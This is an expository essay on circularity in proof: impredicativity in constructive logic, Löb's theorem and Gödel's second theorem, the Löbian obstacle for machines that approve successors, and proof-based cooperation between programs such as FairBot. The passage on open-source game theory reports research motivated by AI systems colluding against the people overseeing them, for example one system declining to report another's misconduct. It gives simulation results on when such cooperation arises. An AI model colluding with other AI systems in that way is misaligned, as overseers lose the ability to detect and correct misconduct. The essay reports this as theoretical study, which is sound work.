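The impredicativity objection may have first appeared in print in Sigekatu Kuroda's 1956 review of Heyting's textbook on intuitionism. Kuroda discussed the fan theorem, whose proof assumes that someone has already carried out a certain construction. That construction may use other theorems of the same kind, which assume earlier constructions, and so on. He saw the same nesting in negation, implication and the notion of a function, and called all of these self-reflexive, a term Gödel had applied to impredicative properties in 1944. Kuroda asked for a clearer analysis because "no proof may be self-reflexive". He had spent the previous academic year in Princeton, where he talked with Gödel and Kreisel, and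 in 1958 Kreisel used the word "impredicative" in print for the concept of proof involved in logical inference.

### Levels and canonical proofs

In the 1960s, Kreisel required a proof of A → B to consist of a method together with a second proof, which shows that the method turns every proof of A into a proof of B. Dean and Kurokawa think he added the second proof to escape the charge of circularity and to make it decidable whether something is a proof. But the second proof does not seem to remove the circularity by itself, since it also has to cover every proof of A.

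The logician Nicolas Goodman then found a contradiction in a naive version of Kreisel's theory. One critic blamed the second proof. Dean and Kurokawa disagree, and trace the contradiction to two principles together. One lets us infer A from "c is a proof of A", and the other lets us get from a proof of A to a proof that it proves A.

Goodman removed the circularity by sorting constructions into levels. The bottom level includes the natural numbers. Each further level contains everything on the level below, all proofs about those objects, and certain additional constructions. He then assumed that any provable statement about objects up to some level has a proof one level higher. This assumption allows "any proof of A" to mean "any proof of A up to a fixed level", which avoids the circle.

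Van Atten points out that the assumption is very strong, because a constructivist who makes it must supply a method for bringing an arbitrary proof down to the required level. Goodman later argued that all constructive mathematics is ultimately about finite computation, so a proof that surveys an infinite totality can't lead to any computation that we couldn't have made without it. Kreisel objected that this restricts constructive reasoning too much, and van Atten agrees. Goodman also admitted that the step from each level to the next "is not a rule which we can understand". He thought that if we did understand it, we could survey the whole constructive universe at once, and the paradoxes would return.

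In 1973, Dummett proposed explaining A → B in terms of canonical proofs of A only. A proof is canonical if its last step introduces the main connective of its conclusion. Van Atten's three-line proof of A is not canonical, because it ends with modus ponens. Prawitz developed a similar approach.

This works only if we can turn every proof into a canonical one, and Dummett never justified that claim to his own satisfaction. In 1977 he identified canonical proofs with derivations of a certain simple form in a formal system, but conceded in the same book that this was problematic. He called his 1991 revision "very shaky". Sentences such as (B → C) → D are the hard case, because a proof of B → C is an operation on proofs of B, and no one can limit in advance how complicated such an operation may be, even if we ask for canonical proofs.

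By 2000 he had changed his mind about the problem and argued that the impredicativity is harmless. He said that to understand B → C, we only have to be able to recognise, when someone presents an operation, that it turns any proof of B into a proof of C, without surveying all the operations that might do so. This seems a better answer than the earlier ones, since people understand many general terms without being able to list what falls under them. But we still need a way to recognise that an operation works on every proof of B, including proofs that nobody has thought of.

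### A type of all types

A bolder approach is to allow self-reference. In *A Theory of Types*, Martin-Löf (1971) treated each proposition as a type whose members are its proofs. An implication A → B is then the type of functions that take any proof of A to a proof of B. By the theory's single axiom, V ∈ V, the type V of all types is a member of itself. Martin-Löf wanted this self-reference because it let him construct objects such as the category of all categories, which comes from category theory, a very general theory of mathematical structures.

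The article contains a proof that the theory is consistent. Its main theorem states that every term, including every term for a proof, reduces to a normal form, which no further computation can simplify. Falsehood in this theory is the proposition that every proposition holds. A proof of it would be a function that produces, for each proposition X, a proof of X. Martin-Löf checked each shape a normal term can have and showed that none is a proof of falsehood. If every proof has a normal form and no normal form proves falsehood, the theory does not prove falsehood.

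The French logician Jean-Yves Girard then derived a contradiction from V ∈ V. Palmgren describes the derivation as a variant of the Burali-Forti paradox, in which the collection of all ordinal numbers would determine an ordinal number greater than all of them. Girard's derivation gives every type in the theory a member, so every proposition has a proof, including falsehood. Since no normal term proves falsehood, the term that the derivation yields for falsehood cannot have a normal form, and the main theorem was therefore false.

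The mistake was in the informal mathematics that Martin-Löf used to reason about his formal theory. He assigns each type symbol a triple consisting of a type, an object of that type, and a relation that determines when an object counts as the computation of a term. He assigns V a triple whose first member is the type of all such triples, where the first member of a triple may be any type. To justify the axiom V ∈ V, he has to show that V's own triple belongs to this type of triples, and he calls this immediately clear. But it is clear only if the type of all triples is one of the types that may appear in a triple. So his informal argument also relied on a type that he had formed by reference to all types and then counted among them.

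The ordinary argument for a system's soundness has the same weakness. It can reveal a slip in the rules, but it can't reveal an error in the system if the person making the argument shares that error. For example, Martin-Löf found the axiom V ∈ V natural both when he wrote it and when he checked it.

According to *Martin-Löf's Type Theory*, his later theories are all predicative, so unlike the first, they cannot interpret second-order logic or the simple theory of types. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet's Calculus of Constructions still allows impredicative definitions, in which a proposition is defined by reference to all propositions. It avoids Girard's paradox by putting the type of propositions inside a larger type but not inside itself. An impredicative definition therefore does not always lead to a contradiction.

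### Tasks and stages

In his later type theory, Martin-Löf made Dummett's missing claim true by definition. An object counts as a proof of A only if mechanical evaluation turns it into a canonical proof of A. Klev, in *Aspects of a Logical Theory of Assertion and Inference*, shows how this supports modus ponens. Suppose that c is a proof of A → B and d is a proof of A. Evaluating c yields a canonical proof, from which we can extract a function f from A to B. By definition, f yields a proof of B for every proof of A. So f(d) is a proof of B.

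To follow the last step, a reader has to apply a general statement about every proof of A to the particular proof d. Harry, who lacks universal instantiation, could not do this. Like the truth-table argument, this argument explains modus ponens to people who can already reason. It also depends on a narrow notion of proof. Van Atten observes that for anyone who does not accept this notion, the claim that every proof reduces to a canonical one is still a substantial thesis.

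In 2009 Martin-Löf became aware of a different circle in his own account, this one in the definition of a valid inference. An inference is valid if its conclusion is correct provided that its premises are. As Klev explains, this definition is circular if "correct" means "demonstrated", because a demonstration is itself a chain of valid inferences.

In lectures since 2015 Martin-Löf has avoided this circle by explaining assertions through tasks. Someone who asserts that 12 is divisible by 4 gives listeners the right to ask for a number that makes 12 when multiplied by 4, and has to be able to produce 3. The assertion is correct if the speaker knows how to do the task. An inference is valid if a speaker who knows how to do the tasks of the premises also knows how to do the task of the conclusion. Neither definition mentions demonstration. The account does assume that we understand what it is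 to know how to do something, but people can have an ability without having demonstrated that they have it. Prawitz has instead suggested that the original circle may be inevitable but harmless.

Klev finds another circle in the rule that lets us infer anything from a falsehood. The quick defence of this rule is that the premise is never correct, so if it is correct, the conclusion is too. Klev points out that this seems to use the rule it defends. He prefers to say that a speaker who asserts something everyone knows to be impossible has broken the terms of the conversation, which frees the others to assert whatever they like. But being free to assert something is not obviously a reason to think it correct, so this defence is weaker than the one for modus ponens.

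Van Atten thinks that Brouwer had the means to avoid impredicativity. For Brouwer, mathematics grows in stages. At each stage, the only proofs that exist are those someone has constructed or has a method for constructing. A function that proves A → B at stage 5 turns each proof of A available at stage 5 into a proof of B. When new proofs of A appear at stage 6, we define the function again, in the same way, for the larger collection. "One function on all proofs of A" is shorthand for this endless series of functions, none of which belongs to its own domain.

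Parametric polymorphism in programming is similar. A program that counts the items in a list works on numbers, words, and kinds of items that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on what the items are. Van Atten argues that, in the same way, a method that uses only the fact that a proof of A has A as its conclusion will also work on later proofs of A.

This attractive account seems to explain how we can be confident about proofs nobody has found yet. But it is partly a reconstruction, since van Atten says that Brouwer never explicitly gives the collection of proofs of A as an example. It also requires us to think of proofs as the mental acts of an idealised mathematician, and to see from the description of a method that it will work at every later stage. Dummett's final answer required much the same insight into an operation.

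### "If A is provable, then A"

Weaver (2011), in *The Semantic Conception of Proof*, objects to the idea that a method for turning proofs of A into proofs of B is a proof of A → B. The paper gives the example of a program that takes four positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, computes aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and prints a verification that they differ. Because Fermat's last theorem is true, the program turns every such choice of numbers into a proof that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. By the constructive definition, this trivial program would therefore be a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

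For implication, Kreisel also required a proof that the method works. Weaver thinks this is still not enough, because we would then know that if A is provable, B is provable, when we wanted to know that if A, then B. He prefers to say that a proof of A → B is an argument that compels us to accept B once we grant A.

The gap between a sentence and its provability matters most for implications of the form "if A is provable, then A". Weaver calls A provable if some argument for it, in any system or in none, compels rational acceptance, so this notion of provability is not Prov(A). The implication looks obvious because we would not call something a proof of A unless it compelled us to accept A.

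Suppose we try to prove, for every A, that if A is provable, then A holds. We start by assuming that A is provable. On the constructive reading, this means we have an argument p and a proof that p proves A. To conclude A, we must go from having a proof that p proves A to the fact that p does prove A. But that step, from "this is provable" to "this is so", is the one we were trying to justify.

We might adopt the implication as an axiom instead. It would then apply to all proofs, including those that use the axiom, so we would be using it to justify arguments whose soundness depends on it. Weaver compares two ways of strengthening a formal system S that we already accept. We may add the statement that S is consistent, because it concerns only reasoning that was possible before we added it. We should not add a statement that the new system, including the statement itself, is consistent, because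 by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this would make the new system inconsistent.

It is not a fault in general for a principle to apply to proofs that use it. Modus ponens also applies to proofs that contain modus ponens. What makes this case different is that the axiom leads to a contradiction. Let L be a sentence that states that its own negation is provable. A shortened version of Weaver's reasoning about L runs:

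1. L. (assumption)
2. "Not L" is provable. (from 1, by what L states)
3. Not L. (from 2, by the axiom)
4. So not L, without the assumption. (from 1 to 3, since L leads to a contradiction)
5. "Not L" is provable. (because we have just proved it)
6. L. (from 5, by what L states)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Weaver replaces the axiom with a rule that lets us infer A only when we have actually established that A is provable. Line 2 holds only under the assumption L, so the rule does not permit line 3, and the argument stops there. Weaver also proves that a small formal system with this rule and such self-referring sentences is consistent.

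Banning sentences like L or limiting "provable" to a fixed stock of arguments could save the axiom, but it would then no longer cover everything we can prove. In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) again rejects the implication as viciously circular. He now accepts the rule only in special settings, where a proof that A is assertible can be constructively turned into a proof of A.

The designers could give M a formal version of the rule, which lets it write down A0 once it has proved Prov(A0). If S is sound, this adds no theorems, because Prov(A0) is then true, so A0 already has a proof in S. The rule would let M act on its assistant's signal without fetching the proof. It would not help when M has proved only "A0 or Prov(A0)". To derive A0 from that, M has to assume each half in turn, and the rule does not apply to assumptions. M would need the implication "if Prov(A0) then A0". It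 can try to derive this in the ordinary way, by assuming Prov(A0) and working towards A0, which is not circular. But by Löb's theorem, M can succeed only if S already proves A0.

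## Why a consistent system cannot prove that all its own proofs are sound

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb answered Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. He proved that a system of ordinary strength can prove "if Prov(A) then A" only if it can prove A. This is why M cannot derive the sentence it needs about its assistant.

### Löb's theorem line by line

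Let S be any system that contains Peano arithmetic and expresses provability in the standard way. Then three conditions hold for all sentences A and B:

- (P1) If S proves A, then S also proves Prov(A).
- (P2) S proves "if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B)".
- (P3) S proves "if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A))".

P1 holds because checking a finished proof is a finite calculation, and S can carry out any finite calculation. P2 describes joining two proofs and adding one step of modus ponens. P3 is P1 turned into a conditional that S itself proves. P1 applies only to sentences that S has proved, so M cannot assume A for the sake of argument and then infer Prov(A).

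The proof also needs a sentence J that refers to its own provability. We build J from formulas that have a blank for a number. Each formula has a Gödel number, so we can fill its blank with its own number, and S can describe this operation because it is a calculation. Let F be the formula "if filling the blank of formula number __ with that same number gives a provable sentence, then A". J is the sentence we get by filling F's blank with F's number. The "if" part of J is then the claim that this same filling gives a provable sentence. Since the filling gives J, S proves that J is equivalent to "if Prov(J) then A".

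Now suppose that S proves "if Prov(A) then A". Then S also proves every line below:

1. J ↔ (Prov(J) → A) (by the construction of J)
2. J → (Prov(J) → A) (from 1)
3. Prov(J → (Prov(J) → A)) (from 2, by P1)
4. Prov(J) → Prov(Prov(J) → A) (from 3, by P2)
5. Prov(J) → Prov(Prov(J)) (by P3)
6. Prov(J) → Prov(A) (from 4 and 5, by P2)
7. Prov(A) → A (the supposition)
8. Prov(J) → A (from 6 and 7)
9. J (from 1 and 8)
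10. Prov(J) (from 9, by P1)
11. A (from 8 and 10)

The first six lines hold for every sentence A, true or false. The proof first uses the supposition at line 7, and four lines later S has proved A. Conversely, if S already proves A, it also proves "if Prov(A) then A", because any conditional follows from its second half. So M can have "if Prov(A0) then A0" only if S already proves A0, in which case M doesn't need the conditional.

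Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false, and consider the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true." If Peano arithmetic is sound, this conditional is true, because there is no proof of the hypothesis. But if Peano arithmetic proved the conditional, it would also prove the hypothesis, which is false. Löb's theorem is about which true conditionals of this kind a system can prove.

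### Gödel's second theorem and its assumptions

Let A be 0 = 1. S proves that 0 and 1 differ, so within S the sentence "if Prov(0 = 1) then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof in S", which is the arithmetical statement that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, S proves this statement only if S also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore never proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Since M cannot prove that S is free of contradictions, it cannot prove that everything S proves is true.

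The argument assumes that S is consistent, but not that it is sound. S must also contain enough arithmetic for the three conditions to hold, and a program must be able to recognise its axioms, since otherwise there may be no arithmetical formula for "this number codes a proof".

It matters that Prov is the standard formula. Suppose we instead define Prov*(A) as "A has a proof, and no smaller number codes a proof of not A". If S is consistent, Prov* applies to exactly the theorems of S, as Prov does. Yet S easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, because S has a proof of "0 ≠ 1" and a finite check shows that no smaller number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Löb's argument fails here because Prov* violates P2 or P3. M could print this "consistency proof", but a doubter would learn almost nothing from it, since it would remain correct even if a larger number coded a proof of 0 = 1.

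M's designers can add the soundness scheme for S as axioms, and if S is sound, the stronger system S+ will be sound too. M can then act on any proof in S, but to act on any proof in S+ it needs the soundness scheme for S+, which S+ cannot prove, again by Löb's theorem. Adding a truth predicate, which lets a system state that a given sentence is true, does not solve the problem. Weaver explains that such a predicate leads to a contradiction if it applies to sentences containing it, and does not cover the new proofs if it is limited to the old sentences.

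### Four ways M gets stuck

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) explores what this would mean for a machine that may act only on proved conclusions. Weaver distinguishes four difficulties. Rewriting M's licence to accept Prov(A0) resolves two of them, the assistant's report and the proof that is too long to write out.

That repair fails when the licence depends on a general statement, "A(n) holds for every n". M may be able to prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without being able to prove the general statement. Weaver's example is the statement that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s. A finite calculation could settle it for each n, but there may be no single reason why it holds for all n. The puzzle is that M still cannot conclude "for every n, A(n)" even when it has proved, as a single theorem, that S proves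 every instance ("for every n, Prov(A(n))").

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether someone could design S so that it always proves the general statement in such cases. Weaver shows that nobody can if S is consistent, has axioms that a program can recognise and contains Peano arithmetic. Let A(n) be "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". M can prove, for all n at once, that S proves A(n). If n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1, a finite calculation confirms this, so S proves A(n). If n is the number of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But "for every n, A(n)" means that S is consistent, which M cannot prove. Accepting "Prov(for every n, A(n))" as sufficient doesn't help either, because M has not proved that sentence.

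A difficulty remains when M proves "A0 or Prov(A0)" without proving either half. Extending the licence to Prov(A0), Prov(Prov(A0)) and so on would not cover this sentence. The designers could instead tell M to ignore every "Prov" when it reads a licence, so that "A0 or Prov(A0)" becomes "A0 or A0". Weaver rejects this because deleting "Prov" can turn a truth into a falsehood. For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Deleting "Prov" turns this into "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

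A permission that refers to itself fails more dangerously. Let the permission W hold if A0 is true or if S proves W. W then covers A0, proofs of A0, proofs that there are proofs, and the combined sentence. But "if Prov(W) then W" follows from the definition of W, so by Löb's theorem S proves W, whatever A0 is. M would then have permission to install any sorting program, including one that deletes the list.

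### Successors in weaker and weaker systems

The 2013 paper is mainly about machines that build other machines. Suppose a machine M is designing a successor that takes an action only after proving, in its own system, that the action is safe. M can verify from the design that the successor follows this rule. But to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, M must infer "this action is safe" from "the successor has proved that this action is safe". M can't avoid this inference by working out every action in advance, because a successor whose every action M could predict would hardly be an improvement on M.

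Löb's theorem prevents a machine M that reasons in a consistent system S from proving in S that its successor's proofs are sound if the successor also uses S. M can approve a successor that uses a weaker system whose soundness S proves, but that successor will need a still weaker system for its own successor. Starting with Peano arithmetic and adding a soundness scheme a hundred times gives a machine that can approve a hundred generations. Starting at an infinite level does not allow an endless chain, because each machine must still choose a definite lower level for its successor, and every descending sequence of such levels is finite.

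The loss of strength affects ordinary mathematics too. In the hydra game, invented by Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches after each cut, and the player eventually wins whichever heads he cuts. Peano arithmetic proves this for each particular height of hydra, but it does not prove it for all heights together, and neither can a successor that lacks the soundness scheme for Peano arithmetic. But Peano arithmetic does prove that it has a proof for each height, so a system can derive the general result if it adds the scheme in a form that covers statements about an arbitrary number.

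Running the sequence upwards instead, so that each system T0, T1, T2 and so on has an axiom scheme stating that whatever the next system proves is true, makes T0 inconsistent. No system has an axiom scheme stating its own soundness, but all the systems have the same form, so T0 can prove that any proof in T0 becomes a proof in T1 if we raise every index by one. T0 can therefore prove that whatever it proves, T1 also proves, and its axioms state that whatever T1 proves is true. T0 thus proves its own soundness, which by Löb's theorem no consistent system can do.

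Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair this by attaching a condition to each axiom. System Tn may rely on the next system's proofs only if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. T0 can check this for 0 by calculation, T1 can check it for 1, and so on, so every machine can approve a successor in the next system. But because proving that all numbers pass the check would prove ZF consistent, T0 can't do it, and so can't complete the argument about raising indices.

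To see why T0 is consistent, suppose it proved a contradiction. Its ordinary axioms are true, so the error would have to come from relying on a false theorem of T1. That theorem would in turn rely on a false theorem of T2, and so on without end. This could happen only if every number passed the check, which would mean that ZF is consistent. A modest extension of arithmetic can carry out this reasoning. If T0 were inconsistent, the extension could verify the contradiction by calculation and prove that ZF is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

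However, T0 proves that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. T0 can show that if every number passed the check, it could prove its own proofs sound and would therefore be inconsistent, so it proves that some number fails. Yet it also proves, for each particular number, that the number passes. If ZF is consistent, T0 is consistent but proves a false theorem, which makes it a poor basis for a machine that acts on what it proves.

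Their other construction avoids this falsehood. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol k for a natural number, and an axiom scheme stating that if k is greater than 0 and the system proves A, then A holds with k − 1 in place of k. If k is 0, the new axioms are true because they never apply. If all the axioms are true when k is 5, then everything the system proves is true when k is 5, so the new axioms are true when k is 6. The same step works from any number to the next, so the axioms are true for every value of k and the system is consistent.

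When a successor proves that an action is safe for the next k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for the next k − 1 steps, provided that k is greater than 0, which the parent cannot prove. People reasoning from outside the system can make k as large as they like and conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps. It is still unclear what k would represent in an actual machine's beliefs. Neither construction is a plausible design, but both show that Löb's theorem doesn't force every chain of successors to grow weaker. Other proposals keep a single system and change the kind of endorsement, either to assertibility, as Weaver does, or to probability.

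### When a loop proves something

In M's case, "if Prov(A0) then A0" is about a sorting program, and whether the program sorts correctly doesn't depend on what S proves. But when a program acts on proofs about its own behaviour, a conditional of this form can follow directly from its code. If S proves that conditional, then by Löb's theorem S also proves the statement about the program's behaviour, which few people expect.

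Critch's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Each program either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other program does.

One simple program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, but adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes them both defect. Critch's more robust program, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most n characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

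When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each copy searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. For large enough n, both copies find a proof and cooperate, even though it seems that both searches must fail because neither copy has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, without giving them hints, and all of them initially got it wrong, as Critch had.

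Let A(n) be the sentence "FairBot with limit n cooperates with its copy". If A(n) has a proof of at most n characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes A(n) true. S can prove this conditional by analysing the code. Ordinary Löb reasoning would now give a proof of A(n), but that proof might be too long for FairBot to find. Critch therefore proves a version of Löb's theorem that bounds proof length. Roughly, if S proves that, for all large n, A(n) is true whenever it has a proof of at most n characters, then A(n) has such a proof for all large enough n. The result also covers differently written programs, provided each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof that the other will.

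This reasoning is not circular, because "FairBot cooperates" is not one of its premises. The premises are the code, the axioms of arithmetic and the fact that FairBot acts on any proof it finds. The proof that FairBot finds can follow the pattern of lines 1 to 11, and it reaches cooperation only at the end. J refers to its own provability, but no line of the proof is used to justify itself. S also doesn't need a general guarantee that its proofs are sound, because the one conditional it needs is a fact about how FairBot works.

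The same loop can also lead to bad results. Consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When it plays against its copy, a proof that the copy will defect would make both defect, so for large n both copies find such a proof and defect. The outcome depends on what the programmer told the program to do when it finds a proof.

The latest treatment of such programs is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which calls FairBot "DupocBot", for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch had assumed that S can verify one of its own proofs with a second proof, also in S, whose length is proportional to the first's. The paper replaces this assumption with a theorem about one concrete system. The theorem's bound is much weaker, a polynomial of degree 16, but it suffices because the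 argument applies it only to proofs far shorter than the limit n. The theory takes up about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Language-model agents wrote most of these lines, and Lean's proof checker accepted the result. Readers still have to judge whether the ten basic definitions match the intended concepts.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an earlier error. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect", and stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every opponent once the limit is large enough. A proof that the program defects would also prove "if I cooperate, you defect", because the "if" part would be false. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and the bounded theorem then implies that the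 proof exists.

They also settled what happens when DupocBot plays the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program's code into the other's, and in their system it also turns any proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. If S is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and the other program cooperates, whatever the limit.

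Successful searches are easier to reason about than failed ones. To predict a program that cooperates because its search failed, an opponent may need to prove, in at most n symbols, that no proof of at most n symbols exists. Duclaux and colleagues could not decide some games, and they trace the difficulty to a bounded version of Gödel's second theorem. For each particular n, S can prove "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", because there are only finitely many such proofs to check. Any proof of this statement has at least about n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has established whether about n symbols would suffice.

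Duclaux and colleagues study these games because they worry that AI systems might cooperate against the people overseeing them, for example when one system is supposed to report another's misconduct. In simulations with eight kinds of program that could read each other completely, every randomly started population ended up cooperating fully, assuming that no short certificates of failed searches exist. If such certificates do exist, 95.9 per cent of the populations did. When the programs had less information about each other, cooperation could depend on a small difference. At one level of caution, no fully cooperative equilibrium existed when the programs' signals removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty about who the opponent was, but at 48 per cent every simulated population cooperated. The simulations did not involve language models, and the researchers acknowledge a large gap between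 their toy programs and such systems.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply an argument like Gödel's to AI systems that may not work by formal proof at all. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
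- A system reasons at human level if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance above zero of finding a solution too.

They prove that no system has all three properties. In the main case, the system has to decide whether a given program halts on every input. They construct a program G, which takes as input a program P and a purported record of the system at work. G first checks whether the record is a possible run of the system that ends with the verdict "P always halts". If it isn't, G halts at once. If it is, G runs P on G's own input, which is P and the record, and returns an answer different from P's.

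If the system is accurate, G always halts, because G runs P only when the system has correctly judged that P always halts. But an accurate system can never judge that G always halts. If it did, we could run G on itself and the record of that judgment, and G would have to return an answer different from the one it returns. People who trust the system can follow the short argument that G always halts, so they can solve a problem that the system cannot.

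These people have an advantage because they assume a premise, and they don't have to reason any better than the system. A system such as M could also prove "if my answers are accurate, G always halts", but it can't prove that its answers are accurate, for much the same reason that it can't prove S consistent. The definition of trust lets people assume that the answers are accurate without saying how they know, and Panigrahy and Sharan allow the assumption to rest on proofs, tests or both. They also note that people may trust an inaccurate system by mistake, in which case the argument about G has a false premise. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that the system is accurate has good evidence that G halts, but no proof.

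The definition of human-level reasoning matters just as much, because a system that solved every problem anyone cared about would still fall short of it if it failed on a single program built from its own code. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that their result does not rule out weaker versions of the three properties. They also don't claim that people reason better than machines in general. Designers can train a new version of the system to handle G, but another such program can then be built from the new version.

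The result still holds under some relaxations of the definitions. One version replaces accuracy with calibration, so that the system's probability of answering "halts" may differ from the program's actual probability of halting by up to 0.25. A calibrated system that always finishes running must still abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. Another version replaces "halts" with "halts within T steps". For any T, there is a program with a short proof, assuming the system is accurate, that it does not halt within T steps, but the system must answer "don't know" about that program unless it runs for almost T steps. The limit therefore doesn't depend on infinite running times, but it still comes from programs that call the system that is judging them.

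### What a self-issued certificate would be worth

Löb's theorem does not block any individual proof. If S proves A0, M can find the proof and act on it. The theorem also gives no reason to suspect S, since it applies to sound and unsound systems alike. M can even vouch for large parts of its own reasoning. For each finite list of its own axioms, Peano arithmetic proves that the list is consistent, and every proof uses only finitely many axioms. But M cannot combine these separate assurances into a single one that covers all its proofs.

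A proof in S that S is consistent would do little to reassure someone who doubted S, since an inconsistent system proves its own consistency too. A consistent system can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. If S is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so we can add the false axiom "S is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system then proves its own inconsistency.

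A proof in a different system can be more informative if the doubter has reason to accept that system. In 1936 Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers and that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. A person who doubts arithmetic may well doubt this form of induction too.

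## Formal systems that endorse their own theorems in a weaker sense

Löb's theorem blocks sentences of the form "if Prov(A) then A" in systems that contain ordinary arithmetic and express provability in the standard way. A system can still endorse its own theorems if its designers weaken the claim, by putting something weaker than A after the "then", or weaken the system, by removing some of the arithmetic. Logicians have tried both. Weaver weakens the claim, with machines like M in mind.

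### Axioms for assertibility

Weaver adds one symbol to the language of arithmetic. □A means that A is assertible, i.e. that there is a rationally compelling case for A, whether or not the case is a proof in any particular formal system. A may itself contain □, so the language can express claims about the assertibility of claims about assertibility. There are six axioms:

1. □(A or B) if and only if □A or □B.
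2. □(A and B) if and only if □A and □B.
3. If □A(n) for some number n, then □(for some n, A(n)).
4. □(for every n, A(n)) if and only if □A(n) for every n.
5. If □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
6. If A, then □A.

The sixth is called capture. Its converse, release, is missing.

Weaver derives most of these axioms from what a compelling argument has to be like. An argument for "A or B" must be an argument for one of the two, which gives axiom 1, and axiom 5 describes joining two arguments. Axiom 3 runs in one direction only. To extract a specific number from a compelling argument that some number has a property, we would have to rely on the soundness of that argument.

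Axiom 4 is the boldest assumption. Suppose that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a compelling argument of its own. To prove the general statement, we have to combine these infinitely many arguments into one, and Weaver accepts this only if proofs may be as large as the collection they cover. So □A can hold because of an argument that no machine could write down.

Capture holds because a compelling argument must be recognisable as one, so anyone who has such an argument for A can also see that A has one. Release would guarantee the conclusions of all compelling arguments, including those that use release, which is the circle Weaver calls vicious. He also gives up excluded middle for □, the principle "□A or not □A", though he keeps it for arithmetical sentences without □. Arguments can be about one another, so whether one is compelling may depend on whether another is, and we cannot assume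 that every such question has an answer.

### A sentence that denies its own assertibility

We can build a sentence N that is equivalent to "not □N", by the method that produced J in the proof of Löb's theorem. With a truth predicate in place of □, such a sentence leads straight to a contradiction. Here the reasoning runs:

1. N. (assumption)
2. Not □N. (from 1, by what N states)
3. □N. (from 1, by capture)
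4. So not N, without the assumption. (from 1 to 3)
5. □(not N). (from 4, by capture)

To contradict line 4 we would have to prove N, which means proving "not □N". Release would let us do this, because "if □N then N" and line 4 together give "not □N". Excluded middle would be nearly as bad, because the system could then prove □(0 = 1), which means that a contradiction is assertible. If □N holds, then by line 5 both N and its negation are assertible, so □(0 = 1) follows. If □N fails, then N holds, which contradicts line 4, so □(0 = 1) follows again.

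The system only narrowly avoids proving □(0 = 1), the statement that 0 = 1 is assertible. Line 4 amounts to "it is false that N is not assertible", and we have just seen that if N is assertible, so is 0 = 1. So the system proves that it is false that 0 = 1 is not assertible. In classical logic the two negations would cancel and leave □(0 = 1). In the intuitionistic logic that Weaver uses they do not cancel, so □(0 = 1) does not follow.

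Weaver concedes that such results come "awfully close to being a contradiction". He defends them by pointing out that mathematicians keep adopting new axioms and that nothing outside mathematics guarantees the growing collection will stay consistent. In his view, a compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous but not impossible. Still, a system with these axioms becomes inconsistent if it adds "0 = 1 is not assertible", which matters to anyone who wants to use □ as a mark of trust.

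### The system's endorsement of itself

For any system S that contains Peano arithmetic and is written in the language of arithmetic, Weaver builds a larger system, S□. Its main axioms are those of S, the laws of logic, induction for sentences that may contain □, and the six axioms above. One more axiom, the jump axiom, states that every main axiom is assertible. Capture already yields □A for each main axiom A separately, but there are infinitely many main axioms, so the general statement needs its own axiom.

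S□ then proves, as a single sentence, that every theorem of S□ is assertible: for every A, if Prov(A) then □A, where Prov refers to proofs in S□. The main axioms are assertible by the jump axiom. The jump axiom is itself a single sentence, so it is assertible by capture. Modus ponens preserves assertibility by axiom 5, and axiom 4 covers steps that have "for every n" in front. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof in S□ is assertible.

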